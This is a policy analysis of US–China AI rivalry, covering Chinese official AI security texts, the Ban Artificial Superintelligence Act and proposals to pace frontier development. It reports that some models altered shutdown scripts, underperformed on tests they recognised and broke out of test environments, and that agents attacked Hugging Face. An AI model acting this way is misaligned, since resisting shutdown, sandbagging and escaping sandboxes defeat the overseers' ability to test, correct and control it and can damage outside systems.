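A slow transition could still be dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main risk is a long, ambiguous period in which states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection because he thinks racing makes developers neglect safety and security. Both can be partly right. Gradual progress eases the commitment problem because power shifts less at any one time, but it gives governments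 longer to misread each other.

Mazarr proposes better intelligence to reduce misreading, yet he also wants the United States to conceal and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy them in a first strike. That protects the country if reassurance fails, but it hides some of the evidence that could reassure China.

### Whether limiting training would be more convincing

None of these proposals recommends a limit on training. Mazarr wants investment to continue, and Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster without restricting progress. But Fearon's theory gives a reason to consider one. A rising state can gain by giving away or restricting the sources of its new strength, because its rival then has less to fear. For this reason, states that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes let others make compensating gains. The equivalent in AI would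 be to share a capability or not train it.

A limit of this kind depends less on American intentions than a promise about use does, so a change of president matters less while the limit holds. It also requires a greater sacrifice, because the United States would give up some of the lead that its officials see as protection.

The strongest promises about use are close to limits on training. Patell and Guest discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible, for instance because American models lacked the necessary abilities. A rival would need evidence about every model it knew of and that no secret ones existed, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. The guarantee would also have to stop a model from inventing dangerous weapons or helping to build a successor that lacked the same restrictions. A government that could prove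 all this would have solved much of the problem of verifying a cap.

### Reversal and exploitation

American policy on AI gives rivals good reason to worry that a promise will not last. Patell and Guest suggest that a national security memorandum could establish a no-first-strike policy. But Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security about 20 months after its publication, and a rival would expect a pledge in the same form to be just as fragile, though a statute would be harder to undo.

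A reversible promise can still be worth making if it keeps the rival from becoming afraid enough to start a war while it is catching up. But a later president could withdraw the promise, which would look like preparation for an attack and might alarm the rival more than if the United States had never promised anything.

Critics may also call any promise to an adversary a concession. Patell and Guest answer that the promise is meant to spare the United States a very damaging war, and that Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory during the Cold War. A promise to respect sovereignty gives up little, since the United States already made one in the United Nations Charter.

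Rivals could exploit the means of enforcing the promise more easily than the promise itself. They might use the threat of war to demand commitments that go well beyond sovereignty, or deceive an active shield so that it stays locked during their own attack. Patell and Guest recognise both dangers, but leave for future research how to limit commitments to reasonable demands. Their proposal is also unilateral, so it would not protect the United States if China gained a decisive advantage first. China would have to make its own credible promise to provide that protection.

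## China: security of the Party, development, and opposition to a slowdown

Chinese and American officials disagree about what is in danger, and reassuring Beijing would require addressing the Chinese concerns. Chinese officials worry about the Communist Party's hold on power, and they count American export controls among the threats. Since the summer of 2026 they have also spoken more often about losing control of AI, but they have not concluded that anyone should do less AI training.

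### Why development counts as security

Chinese officials nearly always mention development and security together. Xi Jinping introduced their doctrine, the "holistic approach to national security", in 2014, and the government restated it in a white paper in May 2025. The doctrine extends security to the economy, technology and culture, and treats political security, above all the Party's rule, as the foundation of the rest. An official who accepts it will see technological weakness as a security problem in its own right, and so will see a limit on AI training as both protecting the country and endangering it by holding back its technology.

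The same pairing appears in China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026. Article 20, as Zou (2026) explains in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, commits the state to supporting algorithm research and building up training data and computing power, and also to improving risk assessment and supervision. Zou, a legal scholar, reads this as a refusal either to treat AI as a hazard to contain or to exempt the industry from oversight. But a cap would limit training data and computing power, both of which the state has committed to expanding.

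The aims for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) are similar. Chen Zhimin (2026) writes in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* that China will seek breakthroughs in basic AI theory and core technologies, develop chips and models together, build more computing infrastructure powered by green energy, and improve its governance of data security. None of these aims limits training.

Chinese diplomats present AI development as a right. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, reproduced by the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. China's July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan asked countries both to build more computing infrastructure and to assess risks. A cap that let the leading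 country keep its advantage would be hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop.

### Loss of control enters the official texts

Chinese officials have described loss of control most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that a national standards committee, TC260, writes under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The committee issued the first version in 2024 and has revised it every year since. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control (China Daily, 2025). He included humanity's long-term survival among the things to protect.

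The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, with algorithms that improve themselves recursively, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond human control. This is close to the recursion that MAIM is meant to deter. The passage is some evidence against Delaney's impression of Chinese scepticism, although a standards committee does not speak for the whole leadership and recursive improvement need not end in superintelligence.

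The committee also cites cases in which some models altered shutdown scripts to continue a task, some deliberately did worse in tests when they recognised them as tests, and others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last description fits the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, although the committee names no company.

Much of this language comes from Xi. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. TC260 repeats that passage almost word for word in its principle on loss of control. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) quotes questions from the same speech, including how people should get along with machines that begin to think, and the committee presents version 3.0 as a search for the answers.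 The repetition shows that the concern has Xi's approval. But multiple documents with the same sentence are weaker evidence of a change in official thinking than they may appear, because their writers could all be copying one speech.

None of the framework's five principles sets a limit on training. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can try new products under supervision and correct their mistakes. It does ask for research on common rules for catastrophic risks, and it proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A regulator would need a scale of intelligence before capping capability, so the framework could one day support a cap. For now, the grades serve to match safeguards to systems.

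TC260 lists countries' use of export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software among the risks inherent in AI, alongside invented answers and poisoned training data. This follows from a doctrine that treats development as part of security, though to an American reader it looks like a trade complaint in a technical document. A Korean column, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, draws too simple a contrast when it concludes that Americans fear technology escaping from humans, while the Chinese fear it escaping the order of the state and society. The column bases its account of American fears on bills in Congress, whereas the White House has worried mostly about rivals. TC260 also describes models that deceive their testers in as much detail as any American agency.

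### The minister's six risks

On 13 September, the day before the framework appeared, the Cyberspace Administration's magazine published an article by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security. His ministry handles both foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces the passage in which he sets out six risks:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
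2. **Cyberattack.** AI finds software flaws in bulk and links them into attacks. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking this new stage.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect data, and Chinese users hand over sensitive information to foreign AI products.
4. **Unequal development.** Certain countries restrict technology "in the name of national security" and so split the global supply chain.
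5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
6. **War.** Algorithms that see, judge and strike more precisely decide who has the initiative on the battlefield. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Chen's six risks do not include AI that escapes human control. The fifth comes nearest, but it concerns responsibility for a decision, and people could still switch the system off. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* nevertheless describes Chen's article as a warning that runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the newspaper that the article reflected private thinking in Xi's government. That may well be true, but the threat to the Party that Chen describes comes from people who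 misuse AI. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, relaying a New York Times report, is closer to the text in saying that Chen seems to dwell more on foreign subversion than on loss of control.

A government that fears foreign propaganda has little reason to limit its own training runs. It will want to control what its citizens see, keep data at home and replace foreign models with domestic ones. These are largely the remedies Chen proposes. According to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, he puts the Party's leadership first, including its control of the internet and of data, followed by closer coordination between departments and a platform for monitoring AI risks. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* adds that he wants more research on chips and software and faster construction of data pools and a national computing network.

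In the part of the article translated by Cowhig (2026), Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". A baseline in this sense is a condition that development must meet, and it need not slow development if developers can meet it along the way. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports a proposal that could go further, for specific laws on AI research and development as well as on its application. Such laws could cover training, but Chen does not say that they should restrict the size of training runs or the capability of models, and a law on research can just as easily promote research.

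### The reply to American calls for a slowdown

Chen's article appeared the day after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no mention of the American calls in Chen's article and no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

On 14 September, a journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports his answer that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Guo did not say whether AI was developing too fast, and "fear-mongering"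 and "confrontation" fit Amodei's claim at least as well as the calls to slow down. Many reports nevertheless treated his answer as a rejection of a slowdown.

He gave a fuller answer the next day, reported in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He said that the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and "prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions, and that the United Nations should play the main role. The ministry thus shared some of the American worry about losing control of AI but rejected the idea that American companies and their government should decide on the remedy.

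State media were harsher. A Global Times editorial quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and to preserve American hegemony. The accusation has some basis. As NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out, he wants the United States to keep its lead and has called for tighter export controls on China. Soviet leaders objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. A Chinese official can believe that AI may escape control and still refuse a slowdown that comes with measures to keep China behind.

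The editorial also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control. This is more persuasive as an argument for sharing information, because developers who don't talk to each other will repeat each other's accidents. It is unconvincing if it means that having more developers at the frontier makes everyone safer.

Opposition to a slowdown extends beyond the government. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that senior executives in Chinese AI companies have generally not proposed slowing down as a safety measure. Their companies are behind in the market, which gives them a commercial reason not to propose it, and contradicting official policy is risky for an executive in China. Their silence therefore reveals little about how dangerous they think AI is.

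### What developers must do before release

China restricts which models reach the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer people in China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires a security assessment and requires the company to file the algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the regulator reviews a chatbot before it launches. The Los Angeles Times likens this to the framework for releasing advanced models that the Trump administration came to support in the summer of 2026, but the American procedure is voluntary.

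The rules barely apply to the training of a model that its developer keeps private. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could train a model of any size and use it to design the next one without filing anything under these rules. For providers that serve the public, Article 7 regulates the data used in training. They must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent where they use personal information and try to improve the data's accuracy. Article 7 does not limit how much computation they use.

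This suits a government that mainly fears what a chatbot might tell millions of people, but like other limits on release, it does little about loss of control. The filings would also be of limited use for verifying a cap, because they leave out training runs that never lead to a product.

Penalties have grown, and Zou notes that under the amended Cybersecurity Law, a network operator that neglects its duties and causes especially serious harm faces a fine of up to ten million yuan, with up to one million for the individuals directly responsible. These fines punish harm after the fact, but China also makes companies submit their products for review and can punish them for refusing. It could therefore impose a domestic limit more easily than the American government could, if its leaders wanted one.

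### Wide use, or a race to superintelligence

Some analysts think Beijing is pursuing superintelligence, as the leading American companies are. Others think it mainly wants to use AI throughout the economy and the state, and cares less about who trains the most powerful model.

The best evidence for the second view is the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. Cowhig, who translates Chinese official texts, describes it as a national strategy for spreading AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The uses range from factory robots to medical diagnosis and care for the elderly. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, describes the intended result as a flywheel with safety built in, in which innovation brings new uses and those uses bring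 more innovation. AI products already had more than 500 million users by June 2026, according to Chen Yixin.

The policy's science programme, however, includes foundation models for research and the automation of research and development. Neither amounts to a plan for superintelligence, but a country that automates research in general will find it easier to automate research on AI. The contrast between wide use and frontier training is also less sharp than the debate suggests, because money and data from hundreds of millions of users can support larger training runs.

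Those who believe that Beijing is racing can point to the language of its security officials. Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena of rivalry between major powers, and wants to mobilise resources nationwide for a leap in the country's overall AI capabilities. Three months earlier, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, had said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Chen is the better guide to policy because he was writing for Chinese officials in a domestic magazine, a different audience from Mao's. But even he describes AI as a strategic industry and does not set superintelligence as a goal.

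According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials have also found signs that entities linked to China are trying to steal or copy the most advanced American models. This suggests that China ultimately wants similar capabilities, and it probably does. But copying is also the cheapest way for an ordinary company to improve a product, and a follower that copies can only reach a level someone else has already reached. These attempts are therefore stronger evidence that China wants to stay close to the frontier than that it wants to reach superintelligence first.

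On balance, the official texts support a position between the two views. Beijing wants AI to be widely used and wants near-frontier models, made with its own chips as far as possible, but it has not said where it would stop. It could reach superintelligence without aiming for it, by improving its models every year, and nothing in Chinese law would prevent this.

### Whether Beijing would accept a cap

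Each view of Chinese aims leads to a different forecast, but much also depends on where the cap is set. If American developers are six months ahead and both countries agree to stop at the current American level, the Americans must stop at once, while Chinese developers can keep improving for six months and catch up. A cap at the current Chinese level would instead make the American lead permanent, unless the Americans deleted the weights of their existing models above the cap or agreed not to use them.

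| Proposal | If Beijing mainly wants wide use | If Beijing wants superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at the level American models have reached | Fairly cheap, since products can still improve | Attractive until China catches up, with a reason to cheat afterwards |
| Cap at the level Chinese models have reached | Tolerable if present models are good enough for most uses | Unacceptable |
| Either cap, with foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres | Conflicts with Party control of data | Also exposes the project |

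Two American analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times disagree about whether being behind in AI makes China more open to an agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China appears more willing to discuss one as it falls behind, and that it is closely watching incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Daniel Remler of CNAS accepts that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule, but he calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want a negotiated solution, particularly from a position of disadvantage.

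They may be thinking of different agreements. A country that is behind has good reason to welcome a cap that holds the leader back and to reject one that preserves the lead. The official texts also give Chan's view some support, since Xi and TC260 both treat control of AI as a problem that calls for international cooperation, but wanting cooperation on safety is a much smaller commitment than accepting a cap on capability. The Chinese and US governments have at least begun to talk, and their trade negotiators discussed AI in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

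Verification may be a greater obstacle than the cap. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads Chen's article as a message that China will never compromise data sovereignty and political security for an international safety agreement, according to World Journal. Chen did not write that, and he listed deeper international cooperation among his remedies. But a minister who wants the Party to control all data will not easily admit foreigners to data centers. He might object less to checks on chips or electricity use, which can show roughly how much computing a site does without revealing what its computers are working on.

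## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: AI treated like an illegal weapon

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime in the United States to build AI above a certain level of capability. Neither the United States nor China currently has such a limit. The Act's sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They present superintelligence as a threat to humanity and to elected government, and they blame American companies for it. They discuss China mainly as a country to negotiate with.

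### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced it that day, but the press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation". According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later.

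Reports also differ on whether the ban covers AI that matches humans or only AI that exceeds them, because the definition changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human capabilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill they introduced excludes AI that only matches humans. Their later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill text in the same way. This definition is still broader than the usual one, under which superintelligence far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

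The earlier wording might have covered a product already on the market. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

AI also counts as superintelligence under the bill if it can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system could meet this test without being good at most things, for instance if it excelled at cyberattacks and at designing viruses.

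A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes a long-standing prediction that recursive self-improvement will carry AI past AGI to systems beyond human comprehension. The bill therefore also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call says the bill bans such systems, whereas The Standard and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* say only that it restricts some of them. This difference matters because current models can already deceive people.

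### Pause, permission and punishment

The bill would also immediately pause advanced AI development. The House version defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. The initial threshold is a tenth of the level at which Biden's order required a report, so about 2,900 of the chips assumed in the earlier calculation could reach it in 100 days. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one. The rule against modification would need an exception for safety repairs, since retraining is one way to correct a dangerous fault in a released model.

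The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. A president could therefore shorten the pause by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

Stan explains that after the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment. This is mandatory licensing, which the White House's June order on frontier models expressly avoided.

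The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Removal is the hardest of these tasks to check, because developers usually retrain a model until it stops showing a behaviour, but the model may keep the ability. Some models have also deliberately done worse on tests they recognised, as the Chinese framework notes, so an inspector could approve a system that was hiding a dangerous capability.

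People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation.

Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But American law punishes private bomb-makers while the government keeps its own arsenal, whereas Casar says he wants no one anywhere to build AI too powerful to control. The ban on biological weapons is a closer precedent because governments gave up those weapons themselves. According to the sponsors' summaries, the bill forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but the summaries don't mention the armed forces. A rival government would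 want to know that the ban covered them too.

### Three systems under the definition

To make the definitions easier to judge, the table applies them to three hypothetical systems, all assumed to be incapable of disempowering humanity.

| System | Proposal of 3 September | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at mathematics only | Outside the ban | Outside the definition of superintelligence |
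| Matches people across most office work | Banned | Outside the definition while it only matches them |
| Able to resist shutdown | Banned, according to the press release | Not superintelligence for that reason alone; the department supervises removal of the ability |

The pause would cover any of the three whose training used 10^25 operations or more.

The mathematical system exceeds humans in only one domain, far short of most domains. But the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and this one might well find better training algorithms. Much would depend on whether the department judged the system by its purpose or its capabilities.

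The office system shows how much the change of wording matters and where the new wording is unclear. Suppose it does each task only as well as a competent clerk but a hundred times faster. A prosecutor could say that its performance exceeds that of humans, and the developer could answer that its abilities do not. They could also argue about whether to compare it with an average person or an expert. On social media, Sanders described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human", a much higher standard than outperforming an average person.

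A system that resists shutdown may be weak in other respects, like a program that edits a script so that it can finish its task. The sponsors treat such resistance as a fault to remove, which seems sensible because a single disobedient act shows little about general intelligence. If the system also hid what it was doing, its ability to deceive humans would make it a possible precursor to superintelligence. A small model might meet the same description without reaching the compute threshold for the pause.

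### The Superintelligence Statement

The idea of a ban predates the Act. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the Superintelligence Statement, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

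Five months later, Sanders brought this demand into a bill, the U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its findings quote the Statement alongside the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The bill would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The September bill restricts models instead, combining a pause like the letter's with a prohibition like the Statement's.

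Unlike the Statement, the bill sets no conditions for ending the prohibition. This makes little legal difference, because Congress can repeal any statute. It may matter more in diplomacy, because a government could find it easier to promise to wait for scientific agreement than to give up superintelligence for good.

### Why possession would bring no security

Supporters of prohibition argue that no country could use superintelligence as a weapon, because the system would not obey its makers. On this view, the first country to build it would suffer the consequences along with everyone else, so a state has as much reason to avoid building it as to stop a rival from doing so. American officials who seek a lead in AI assume instead that a country can use what it builds.

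In support, Sanders says that the leaders of AI companies admit they do not fully understand their technology and are losing control of it. He also cites the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control their current systems, though the operators did eventually stop the agents. Whether anyone could control a superintelligence is a separate question.

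Casar adds that the "wrong humans" might use superintelligence. This fits badly with the claim that possessing it brings no security, because if criminals or a foreign army could use it, the United States could too. The risk of misuse may still justify a ban, but for a different reason.

One can support the bill without being certain of disaster. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed it, thinks that superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. How much certainty the argument needs depends on what rivals will do. Let *q* be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence keeps control of it, and *r* the probability that a rival builds it if the United States does not. Let *G* be the American gain from having it under control, *R*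 the loss if a rival has it under control, and *L* the loss if nobody does. If only one country builds it, the United States does better to abstain when

(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*L* > *q*(*G* + *rR*).

Suppose *G* and *R* are both 100 and *L* is 1,000. These numbers are invented, as are the probabilities in the table.

| Chance of keeping control | Abstaining is better if the rival's chance of building is below |
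|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 95% | Never better |

Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of keeping control should therefore accept a ban even if a rival will probably go ahead. Someone who puts that chance at 90 percent should accept one only if the rival will almost certainly stop too. The calculation assumes that both countries are equally good at keeping control, so someone who trusts American developers more than Chinese ones would have less reason to abstain. A treaty that China kept would bring *r* close to zero, which makes the case for a ban much stronger under an agreement than when one country acts alone.

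### Acting before China does

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that China would not stop just because the United States did, and that the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage while leaving the underlying risks in place (ITIF, 2026). He also called the benefits of AI tangible and many of the worst risks speculative.

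Castro was responding to the earlier, wider definition. Under the narrower one, the prohibition probably bans little that American companies now sell, so most of the immediate burden comes from the pause. The pause would halt large training runs in the United States while Chinese developers continued, and it would end when the department was ready, regardless of what China had agreed to.

Sanders answers that the United States and China can cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. But both superpowers gave up missiles under the INF Treaty, and Reagan did not scrap the American ones before negotiating. His example supports a mutual prohibition better than an immediate American pause. Casar responded to the demand that an international agreement come first by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That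 is a reasonable answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address China.

The bill partly addresses development in other countries. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, a task the new department would share with the State Department. It would also commit the country to using export controls to hinder development abroad. These controls could slow Chinese developers during the pause, but Chinese officials regard them as a threat, so using them might make an agreement harder to reach. The bill leaves the terms of any agreement to negotiators, while some treaty proposals set limits on training compute.

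Domestic oversight could make an agreement with China more credible. A department that saw developers' plans and inspected their models could assure China that no developer had started recursive self-improvement, although China would still want some way to verify that.

### A vague crime and a powerful department

Vagueness matters more in a criminal law than in a statement of principle, because an engineer who risks prison needs to know before a training run whether the resulting model will be illegal. But developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do. Limiting the longest prison sentences to reckless violations should protect people who test carefully and follow an approved plan. The sponsors also rely on a board of scientists to advise the department. Scientists can develop better tests, but someone must still decide how many fields count as "most domains".

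The department's powers are another reason for caution. A president in a dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon has been with Anthropic, could delay that company's charter or order its systems disabled. Sanders replies that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" already decide the future of the technology and that the public should decide instead. He has a point about the companies, but giving the decision to a department that answers to one president is not the same as giving it to the public. The advisory board could warn against abuse but not prevent it, so courts and Congress would have to provide most of the restraint.

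Others doubt that AI needs its own regulator. According to Forkast, all G20 members endorsed principles in early September that advise governments to rely on each sector's existing rules. A health regulator may be able to assess a medical chatbot this way, but loss of control during training belongs to no particular sector. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, takes a more limited approach that requires no new department. It would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

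### After the midterm elections

In September, Sanders urged candidates to raise the issue in the campaign, saying they "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). He and Casar said their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the bill, called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence from the first day of the new Congress.

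Their victory makes a hearing more likely, but the bill still has only a small chance of becoming law soon. Both versions are still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If Congress then passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. In September he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He seems to have meant AI in general, but since he refuses to restrict the technology, he is unlikely to sign a law that pauses it.

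The elections also did not give Democrats a clear mandate for a ban. Voters in many places opposed new data centres, but Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that electricity prices and noise drove much of that opposition. Voters who opposed data centres for those reasons did not necessarily accept that superintelligence threatens human survival.

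Measures short of a ban have broader support. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. Even some of the sponsors' allies want less than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for confronting the danger but favoured "a more measured approach", and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

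## Pacing the frontier: slowing down while ahead

The bill Sanders and Casar introduced would pause large American training runs regardless of what China does. Dario Amodei and some other heads of AI companies favour pacing instead, which would slow frontier development without stopping it. Amodei would base the size of the slowdown on how far America leads China.

On this view, a lead is worth having because the leader can spend part of it on safety. Amodei said in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that time to make its own systems safe and still be in front. If the United States and China were level, he said, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. He therefore wanted export controls on chips, which widen the lead without requiring American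 developers to go faster.

American officials and Amodei both fear a Chinese lead. The officials treat an American lead as protection in itself, so they have no reason to give it up by slowing down. Amodei also fears losing control of American systems, so he sees the lead as partly wasted if it is never used to take more time on safety.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. A few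 days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that acceleration might become so high "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. A company can agree to that and keep training as fast as it can. The request is still useful because governments would need years to build some of these tools and could not improvise them in an emergency.

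### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) asked companies to slow down immediately, for two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

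Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He thinks present models are very informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. This answers people who ask how the extra time would be used. But next year's models will probably be even more informative, so the argument for slowing down now also depends on his claim that the danger is now growing faster than researchers' understanding.

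He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
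3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

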